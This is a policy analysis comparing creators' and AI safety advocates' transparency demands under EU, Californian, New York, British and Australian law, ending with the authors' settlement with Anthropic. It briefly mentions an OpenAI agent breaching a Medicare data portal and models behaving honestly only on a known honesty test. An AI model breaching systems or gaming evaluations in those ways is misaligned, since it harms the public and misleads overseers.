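Surveys show that creators fear for their work. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, checking portfolios or similar evidence from most of them. Of those who answered, 99% disliked generative AI, 80% believed they were competing with it and 90% reported fewer opportunities to earn income. Some described being fired, and others now record themselves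 at work to prove that a person made the picture. The researchers recruited partly through their own social networks and told people the survey was about effects on the workplace, so it probably attracted artists with strong complaints.

Artists' fear for their profession predates today's AI systems. *Glaze* (2023), a project to protect artists from AI imitation of their style, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI to reduce job security for some of their colleagues, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. However, Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some creative workers expected AI to make them more productive and doubted that it could match the quality of human work.

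None of these researchers reported asking artists whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and the survey that Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reanalyzed does not measure this either. Its "threat" question is about danger to art workers, and its other topics are usefulness, ownership, compensation and transparency. Even on those topics, the 252 artists disagreed so much that only 7.1% of them gave the most common combination of answers. It is unclear how many creators think catastrophic risk is hype. Some surely do, but many may never have had a reason to decide, and safety advocates have a better chance of persuading them than of converting Bender and Hanna, who mocked Sanders's "descent into doomerism" in a May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

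## Disclosure of training data and disclosure of safety tests

People who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI can still agree that AI companies should tell the public more. The voice actors' association NAVA, for example, backed a training-data bill and a safety bill in the same 2024 letter. But creators want to know which works a developer copied, while safety advocates want to know what its safety tests found. The European Union, California and New York now have laws on one or both subjects, which differ in what a developer must reveal and to whom.

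### Europe's single law for both

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). Because the most advanced models may pose "systemic risks," their developers must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are the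 main concerns of safety advocates.

The copyright policy matters because EU law has no general fair use defense. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. A website owner can reserve it with robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should leave alone. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether this exception covers AI training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), issued in November 2026 by one of the court's advisers, argues that training involves copying but causes rights holders no "unreasonable prejudice." The judges don't have to follow the opinion, but if they do, European novelists will depend largely on opting out and will need to know whether developers respected their choice.

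The training summary is supposed to help rights holders find out whether developers used their work. Developers must fill in a template, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says covers the names of crawlers, the period of collection, all large public datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains that the developer scraped. Small firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers don't have to list individual books, songs or pictures, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. A developer that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

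In July 2025 the Commission also published a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters, and the transparency chapter is mainly a form for technical documentation. The law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that signatories of the copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that recognize opt-outs, take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, developers write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. They have to publish a summary of these documents only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

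A novelist therefore gets a public document with little detail, while most of the detail about safety tests goes to a regulator in confidence.

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI must still obey the Act's copyright rules and prove in some other way that it does. Its choice resembles a separate deal, except that the concession went to safety advocates instead of creators.

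### The rights holders' protest and the start of enforcement

Forty organizations protested against the code and the template on July 30, 2025, in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). IFPI represents record companies worldwide. Federations of actors, musicians, writers and journalists signed alongside labels, film producers and publishers, so creators and rights holders who argue over licensing fees were on the same side. The signatories complained that the Commission had largely ignored their comments and that the template would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the works developers had used.

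The 40 organizations asked the Commission to enforce Article 53 of the Act, which contains the copyright and summary duties. They didn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, or the code's safety chapter. Although the Act already contained both groups' demands, the creative organizations campaigned only for their own. Trade bodies usually keep to their own subject, so the omission isn't a sign of hostility.

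The European Parliament sided with rights holders in March 2026. Its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution without legal force, calls for developers to provide an itemized list of every copyrighted work they train on. Peers in Britain's House of Lords had fought for a similar duty a year earlier. The resolution also calls for courts to presume that a developer who doesn't disclose fully has used the work in dispute, unless the developer proves otherwise. An author can rarely prove what is in a private dataset, so this presumption would probably help more than a longer summary of the training data.

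Few developers took the summary duty seriously in its first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models in December 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries from any developer by January 12. The AI Office could not punish anyone until August 2, 2026, and many more summaries appeared around that time. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by Blankvoort and Pandit's group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one.

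The AI Office can also demand technical documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On August 24, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, called the requests less simple than their title suggested. The Dublin researchers say the office is also investigating the training summaries.

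The procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Rights holders and safety advocates may therefore not get a quick answer.

### American laws on one subject at a time

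California's AB 2013, *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (California Legislature, 2024), deals only with training data. Since January 1, 2026, it has required anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" used to develop it. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether copyright protects any of the data. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill, its five listed supporters included the Concept Art Association but no group known for its work on catastrophic risk.

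Two other bills would let owners ask about their own works. AB 412, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored in 2025, would make developers record the copyrighted works they know they trained on and reply to owners who ask whether theirs are among them. The Assembly passed it, but it stalled in the state senate that year. According to the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, the TRAIN Act in Congress would let copyright holders obtain subpoenas that force a developer to disclose the copyrighted works it used. A developer couldn't answer such a subpoena with a paragraph about "publicly available data," which is enough under AB 2013. Senator Marsha Blackburn included the TRAIN Act in her draft of a federal AI law in March 2026.

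California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal only with safety. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

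Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and must not punish employees who report serious dangers. RAISE, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes broadly similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to list the works they trained their models on.

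### What a novelist and a safety evaluator learn about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put its model GPT-6 Astra on the European market on September 3, 2026. A novelist might want to know whether OpenAI trained the model on a particular novel, and an outside safety evaluator might want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Law or bill | What the novelist learns | What the safety evaluator learns | Overlap |
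|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | The amount of text, one dataset, the crawler's name and the opt-out policy, but no titles or websites | The date of the latest data and which earlier models generated some of it | Size, dates and broad types of source |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Nothing | Whatever OpenAI chooses or has to publish; the AI Office sees more | None |
| AB 2013 | That some of the data may be under copyright | Almost nothing | Broad types of source |
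| AB 412 or the TRAIN Act, if passed | Whether the novel was in the training data | Nothing, unless the evaluator owns a work | A possible check for test questions |
| SB 53 | Nothing | The safety framework, a summary of the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators | None |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as under SB 53 | None |

The novelist would start with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is seven pages long. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It gives categories such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals" in the space for domain names. People upload pirated books to document-sharing sites, so the first category might worry the novelist, who can't check it without the sites'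 names. OpenAI ticked "Other" on the form's yes-or-no question about whether it has licensed data from rights holders.

The California filing is even less useful. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few short paragraphs and names no datasets. It says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the company's EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The earlier date presumably covers archives that other people had collected, but OpenAI should explain the difference.

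Anthropic discloses little more. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 mentions .com, .org and .net in response to the question about domain names. It also says that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts," which presumably means printed books. A novelist would want to know that, but would be more interested in which books were used. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) noted that neither company had identified specific datasets in its first California filing, and predicted that other developers would probably copy their approach.

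The safety evaluator can use two facts in OpenAI's EU summary. Some of the data dates from as late as August 6, 2026, so the model may have trained on any test that was online before then. OpenAI also trained it on text generated by GPT-5.6 and other earlier models, whose flaws may have carried over. But in the summary, OpenAI discloses nothing about biology beyond a general reference to scientific content. To learn what the model could do with a pathogen, the evaluator needs the risk assessments that OpenAI publishes under SB 53, to which information about novels is irrelevant.

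Developers often describe both training data and safety tests in the system card they publish when they release a model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic describes its web crawler and the kinds of data it bought or generated. The same card reports the results of safety tests. Covering both subjects in one document doesn't help a novelist when the passage on data is as vague as the official summaries.

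### Whether data disclosure makes AI safer

A model acquires dangerous knowledge from its training data, so outsiders have a reason to ask what the developer left in. Model Republic's criticism of Anthropic's California filing, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argued that the public should know whether models trained on "information about virology or biothreat research." If a developer says that it removed such research, an expert who could see the list of removed papers could judge how well the filter worked. But the list would also help an attacker, so an inspector should see it in private. That arrangement wouldn't work for novelists, who need a list that any author can search.

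Test contamination gives safety advocates a stronger reason to care about training data. When a test's questions and answers are in that data, a model may reproduce the answers without having the skill. In a test of dangerous abilities, that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of behavior, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. A model trained on descriptions of a well-known honesty test may respond honestly only on that test. To rule this out, an evaluator has to know whether a particular text was in the data, and the novelist wants to know the same thing.

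Neither of them can answer that question from current summaries, but it would help to add which version of Common Crawl the developer used. Common Crawl comes out in dated versions, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers who use it don't disclose which one. If they did, an evaluator could search that version for the test, and a novelist could search it for the novel. They still couldn't be sure that the developer had kept the page after filtering, but they would know far more than they do now.

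Supporters also hope data disclosure will get companies used to outside scrutiny. A developer that must explain where its data came from has to keep records, which a safety inspector could later use. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in defense of AB 2013, argues more generally that transparency laws can break companies' monopoly on information about how they build AI systems. That is possible in the long run, but the first results are poor. The AI Accountability Lab concluded in August that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. xAI, which had refused to sign the copyright and transparency chapters, got a C for usefulness for Grok 4.5, higher than OpenAI or Anthropic got for any model.

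### Objections to disclosure

Developers can write more specific summaries. A March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press reported that large developers were avoiding the EU summary duty and that open-source developers were ahead of them. The French firm Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have since received some of the Dublin tracker's highest grades. But those developers choose to document their data openly, and they face less danger from lawsuits. A frontier developer that named a pirate library on an official form would be giving evidence to every author who wanted to sue. Publishing the result of a biology test carries no comparable risk, so creators can expect more resistance to disclosure of training data than safety advocates meet over disclosure of safety tests.

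Developers also argue that their choice of data is a trade secret, which was one of xAI's grounds for suing to block AB 2013. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. The European Parliament went further and declared that merely identifying other people's content in the data reveals no trade secret. The developers have a point about the proportions in which they mix sources and how they clean them, because a competitor could copy those methods, but learning the title of a novel in the dataset would help a competitor much less.

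xAI's other main argument, that the state may not compel it to speak, threatens both groups. The judge refused to suspend the law, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Ten days later it had not ruled, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest but the constitutional arguments worth watching. If the appeals court decided that California can't make a company describe its data, developers would probably argue next that the state can't make them publish a safety framework either.

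Safety advocates therefore have a good reason to defend a law that was written for other people. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is one of the few groups that have worked on both kinds of disclosure. One of its fellows signed the voice actors' letter, and the group later supported SB 53. It also published a guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, as organizations prepared briefs in support of the law.

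In Europe, experience with one duty generally helps with the other, because the AI Office supervises both. One investigator could ask a company about the books it trained on and its tests for bioweapons risk in the same letter. Experience carries over much less in the United States, where different bodies handle each duty. California's attorney general is responsible for AB 2013, incident reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and copyright holders would get TRAIN Act subpoenas through the federal courts. A legislature could give any of these bodies more power and money without changing the others.

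### A search that both groups could use

Rights holders and AI safety advocates therefore use the word "transparency" for two different sets of rules. Even in Europe, where one law contains both, a developer could comply fully with one set and break the other. The closest thing to a common rule would be a right to search a model's training data for a particular text, which a novelist could use to look for a chapter and an evaluator could use to look for a set of test questions.

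AB 412 and the TRAIN Act come close to creating such a right, though only for copyright owners. An organization that writes safety tests usually owns the copyright in its questions, so it might be able to use either bill to check for contamination. That would give safety advocates a practical reason to lobby for a creators' bill. It is unclear whether any safety group has considered this.

A developer that let every author search its training data would meet most of the creators' demands for transparency, but could still keep the results of its safety tests to itself. The searches would reveal nothing about whether a model can design a pathogen or resist shutdown.

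## Britain's dispute over copyright and its delayed AI bill

The European Union passed a single law with duties on both copyright and safety. British ministers planned a bill covering both subjects in 2025 but had not introduced it by December 2026. Safety advocates could blame the copyright dispute for delaying a bill that was originally about safety alone, though the order of events only weakly supports this.

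### The opt-out proposal

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), ministers at first preferred to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. In return, developers would have new transparency duties.

American creators in the Human Artistry Campaign ask for a right to opt out, while British creators fought one, because the two groups start from different legal positions. American courts may yet decide that developers need no permission at all, in which case an opt-out would be a gain. Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK* (2026) explains that in Britain, unlicensed copying for training infringes copyright unless a statutory exception applies. Under the government's plan, a photographer who did nothing would have lost that protection and been treated as having given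 permission.

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which brought together publishers, music companies, news organizations and creators' groups, campaigned against the plan. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers ran a shared protest on their front pages. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Kingsley Napley reports that the creative industries strongly resisted the opt-out and that there was broad support for licensing that requires consent.

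### Baroness Kidron's amendments

The campaigners also wanted a law that would let them find out who had copied their work. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government measure on data sharing and digital public services, was already going through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, tried to add a transparency duty to the bill. She said creators didn't deny AI's value but objected to having to "build AI for free with our work, and then rent it back" (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *AI and copyright*, 2025).

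Her amendment would have given copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works a developer had used and how it had obtained them. It would not have banned anything or set a price. Its supporters believed that British law already forbade the copying and that owners lacked only the evidence to sue.

The Lords defeated the government repeatedly, once by 287 votes to 118, and the elected House of Commons kept reversing the defeats. Kidron asked for less as the dispute went on. Amendment 49B required regulations within 12 months of the Act, and the next version, 49D, linked them to a government report on copyright and AI. By June 2025 she was asking only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill, in amendment 49F (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*).

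The Commons formally rejected both 49B and 49D because they would involve public spending, a reason that required no argument about copyright. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave fuller reasons on May 22, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces. He objected that 49D contained no enforcement powers and would let each future minister use the regulations differently. These are real weaknesses, but a proper enforcement body would have cost more public money, so Kidron could hardly have met Kyle's objection about enforcement without strengthening the formal objection to spending.

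In the same speech, Kyle said he regretted that naming a preferred option had made him appear to take a side, and that he no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together. So although the campaign lost the vote on transparency, it had weakened the government's support for its own plan.

The Lords gave way on June 11. The final Act requires the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The last round of amendments shortened the deadline from 12 months to nine and required a progress statement within six, according to Parallel Parliament. Kyle had also announced a cross-party working group on the subject, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

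The Data (Use and Access) Act gave AI developers no new permission to train on copyrighted material. Unlicensed training in Britain remained as unlawful as before, and it was still just as hard for a novelist to detect. As the minister Chris Bryant told the Commons, "not a single word of copyright law will have changed" (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*). *UK Passes Data Bill Without Controversial AI Copyright Clause* (Jackson, 2025) is therefore misleading when it describes the result as a bill that allows training on copyrighted material without the owners' knowledge.

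### Whether copyright delayed the safety bill

The Labour government had planned a narrow AI bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to its AI safety institute for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The bill was expected before Christmas 2024, but three Labour sources said ministers had delayed it until at least the summer of 2025. City AM attributed the delay to the deregulatory mood in Washington and to fear of discouraging American investment. In March 2025, Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* gave much the same explanation and noted that Britain had also declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

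Copyright became part of the plan a few months later. Kyle told the Commons on May 22 that he was proposing "a comprehensive solution in legislation" for the AI and creative sectors. A Labour colleague asked for the date of the "promised AI and IP Bill," but he did not give one. In June, *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) reported that the comprehensive bill would include copyright rules and wouldn't be ready until the following summer. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, relaying a Guardian story, put the delay at a year or more and said the new bill would cover both safety and copyright.

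| Period | Copyright | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Consultation on the opt-out | Narrow bill slips from Christmas to at least summer |
| May–June 2025 | Kidron's amendments fail; the Act promises reports | Ministers plan a wider bill, at least a year away |
| March–May 2026 | Ministers set the opt-out aside and choose no replacement | The government's new program contains no AI bill |
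| October 2026 | AI minister says existing law already blocks frontier training | He sees no need for a bill; a clause on AI companies appears in a cybersecurity bill |
| December 2026 | No reform | Business secretary rejects a frontier AI law |

Ministers combined copyright and AI regulation in one planned bill, which was due later than the narrower one. They may have had two motives. Promising creators a bigger bill helped to get the data bill through the Lords. Nobody could expect a bigger bill soon, which also suited a government already nervous about regulating American companies.

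Events in 2026 help to separate these explanations. In March the government published its report on copyright and AI and announced that it would not change the law for now. Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* (2026) found a "picture of caution" in it, with key decisions deferred until there was more evidence. If copyright had been the main obstacle, ministers could then have returned to the narrow safety bill. Instead, officials were saying that no AI bill would appear in May, according to a PYMNTS report citing the Financial Times. The King's Speech of May 13, which set out the government's planned legislation, did not include a standalone AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

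The speech alone doesn't settle the matter, because two months is a short time to revive a bill. The government's later statements are better evidence. On December 6 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on frontier AI because Britain might lose "access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that he opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Officials also worried that Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator.

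Britain's dependence on the United States therefore explains the delay better than copyright does. It was holding up the bill before copyright became part of the plan, and it was still the stated reason nine months after ministers had shelved copyright reform. The link to copyright may have set safety advocates back by up to a year, but only if ministers would otherwise have introduced the narrow bill in 2025, and their conduct since then makes that doubtful.

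### Copyright as an excuse not to regulate

In autumn 2026, copyright did damage the case for a safety law in a different way. At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build such a system, and that under its copyright rules "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model." He said he therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill."

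John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought the minister was overstating the law. Developers may train on their own or licensed material, and those who copy without permission risk a civil lawsuit but are unlikely to be prosecuted. A company that can afford licenses could lawfully train a dangerous model in Britain.

British copyright law does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over the training of an image generator, but abandoned that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A model trained abroad would be no safer for the people whom safety advocates want to protect.

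Narayan's argument should worry both groups. Creators might welcome a minister who agrees that unlicensed training is illegal, but he was using their rights as a reason not to act and wasn't offering to help enforce them. Safety advocates would find it harder to ask for a new law if creators won stricter enforcement and ministers presented that as a ban on dangerous AI.

The government hasn't ruled out all legislation. In October it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power is weaker than a duty to test every frontier model before release, which Reynolds has since rejected, but it would give safety advocates part of what they want. Ministers proposed it without waiting for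 an agreement on copyright.

### Creators' campaigns in 2026

British creators kept campaigning after the government set the opt-out aside, because they still had no right to know what developers had copied. Five children's book illustrators, including Chris Haughton and Benji Davies, ran a campaign called We Are Better Than This in support of a petition asking Parliament to protect creators' rights and legally require AI companies to disclose their training data. Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. The illustrators also speak of defending "children's futures against big tech," a broader aim than copyright, but they don't ask for safety tests.

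In October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched a charter on the use of generative AI with a warning about "existential threats" from unregulated AI. Davis (2026) reported in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* that the society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, urged the government to use its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to protect citizens' safety and enforce copyright law. She asked for both in one sentence, which neither the Human Artistry Campaign nor the European rights holders had done.

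The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) is much narrower. Publishers, agents, prize bodies and other organizations that sign it promise to assess the risks of each use of AI, disclose AI-generated material and get consent before using a creator's work for training. They also promise to favor AI services trained on licensed data where they can. None of these promises binds a frontier developer, and the charter admits that it "won't solve the largescale societal threats" of unregulated AI. At launch it listed seven signatories, including the society.

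This is modest evidence that a creators' organization can start to care about wider dangers after defeating the proposal that alarmed it most. The evidence would be stronger if the society had named a safety rule it wanted, or if ministers had already given its members transparency and payment. The society was still waiting for both, so a frightening account of AI also helped its campaign for them.

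It is unclear whether British safety groups and creators' bodies ever campaigned together. The charter's named partners are all creative organizations: the Creators' Rights Alliance in Britain, and writers' groups in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. By then, each side had support in Parliament that the other could have used. ControlAI had built its coalition of British lawmakers, and Kidron had shown that peers would repeatedly vote against the government on training data.

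In the May 2025 debate, the MP James Frith asked Kyle whether every AI developer should have to be transparent, regardless of what copyright law required. A duty that broad could have covered safety tests as well as training data. Kyle called transparency essential but promised to deliver it "on behalf of creatives," and the two did not discuss the broader duty further in their exchange.

### Australia in November 2026

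Australia's government has handled copyright and AI safety separately, and it has been tougher on safety. In October 2025 it ruled out an exception that would let developers mine copyrighted works, a decision that artists and media workers celebrated, according to Global Voices (2026). In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that using Australian work without the artist's control was theft.

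Two months later a senator published confidential government proposals that took the opposite direction. *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Williams, 2026) describes two options. One would let an AI company train on any unprotected Australian material once it had deals with enough rights holders. The other would rely on licensing deals with industry bodies that also covered non-members. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to protect their work digitally. The government wanted American investment, and an OpenAI vice-president reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia while the copyright barriers remained.

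Rights holders abroad joined the protest. In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing groups, warned Albanese that the plans would hurt creators and cause "AI stagnation" by destroying the market for licenses. A safety advocate who wants AI to slow down would find it hard to sign that letter. According to The Point's *'Disbelief and anger'* (2026), more than 400 individuals from cartooning and comics signed an open letter within four days.

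On November 10, while the copyright plans were still under discussion, the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. An OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The regulator would be able to penalize companies that refused independent checks of their models or were slow to report cybersecurity incidents, according to Williams (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider new criminal penalties, and its advisers suggested an offense for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

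If both plans became law, safety advocates would get much of what they want, while creators would lose the protection they had in 2025. The reverse happened in California, where Newsom signed the likeness bills and vetoed SB 1047. Australian safety advocates would have to decide whether to support illustrators and musicians who could no longer do much to help them. The two groups would share one argument, because the company whose agent broke into the Medicare portal is also pressing Australia to relax its copyright law.

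## The authors' settlement with Anthropic and the effect of copyright suits on AI development

While British and Australian creators lobbied ministers, three American authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. A year later, the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, helps show whether a large payment gives creators a reason to side with the company that made it. It also bears on whether copyright suits will slow AI developers down or make them more careful, as safety advocates might reasonably hope.

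### From the first claims to the settlement

The plaintiffs were the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. According to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026), they alleged that Anthropic had infringed copyrights by downloading datasets of books without permission. The downloads came from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. Anthropic answered that it had used the books to train language models and that fair use allowed this.

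In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, as was some of its scanning of printed books, according to *Plaintiffs Propose Plan for Landmark $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Process with Anthropic*. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies that the company had kept in its library, and he ordered a trial on damages. PYMNTS put the number of pirated titles at more than seven million.

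A developer can comply with a ruling like this by buying the books it uses. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that books cost about $20 each and "they should've just bought them." At that price, one copy of each of the seven million titles would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

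Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, but most of the pirated titles fell outside the class. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. About 482,000 books met these conditions. The registration rule probably shut out many foreign and self-published authors, whose books Anthropic may also have downloaded.

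The trial, due to start on December 1, 2025, put Anthropic at serious financial risk. In US copyright cases, the owner of a registered work can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the total could have been between $362 million and $72 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) gave a maximum of $1 trillion, which is consistent with the highest award for all seven million titles. It quoted the law professor Ed Lee, who saw "at least the potential for business-ending liability," and reported that Anthropic essentially agreed. The two sides announced a settlement on August 26, 2025.

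### The terms

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. She called it "fair, reasonable, and adequate" and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). The main terms come from the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) and Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September.

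| Term | What the parties agreed or the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Works | More than 482,000 listed books, of which owners claimed 449,731 |
| Total | $1.5 billion plus interest, a little over $3,000 per listed book |
| First payment | About $2,203.56 per claimed book, roughly 70% of the award |
| Author and publisher | Half each by default for trade and university-press books |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111, about 6.8% of the fund |
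| Claims the owners give up | Past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, including for training, up to August 25, 2025 |
| Claims the owners keep | Unlisted books, later conduct, and anything that AI models generate |
| Future training | No license |
| Files | Anthropic destroys the pirated files but keeps its scans of printed books |

The first payment is less than $3,000 per book because Anthropic still owed $450 million when the lawyers calculated it. The lawyers expected the fund to hold about $1.083 billion by mid-November. After fees, expenses, a reserve for costs and $15,000 for each of the three named plaintiffs, about $991 million would remain for the 449,731 claimed books. The last installment should add roughly $930 per book before interest. An author who shares equally with a publisher would receive a little under $1,600 per book in total.

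According to Pearl Cohen's *Federal Court Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the lawyers had asked for 12.5% of the fund, or $187.5 million, much more than they were awarded. The judge found that this would have paid them nearly seven times their normal rates. Three law firms that she left out of the fee award have appealed, but they dispute only the fees, so their appeals don't delay payments to the authors.

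The equal split was a default that owners could change. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that the lawyers made it optional because nobody could have reviewed every publishing contract. The Authors Guild told members that self-published authors, and authors who had recovered their rights from a publisher, would receive the full award. *Good News Update*, from the textbook and academic authors' association TAA, said textbook authors were the only group not protected by the 50/50 default, though Macmillan later changed the split for its educational works to 50%.

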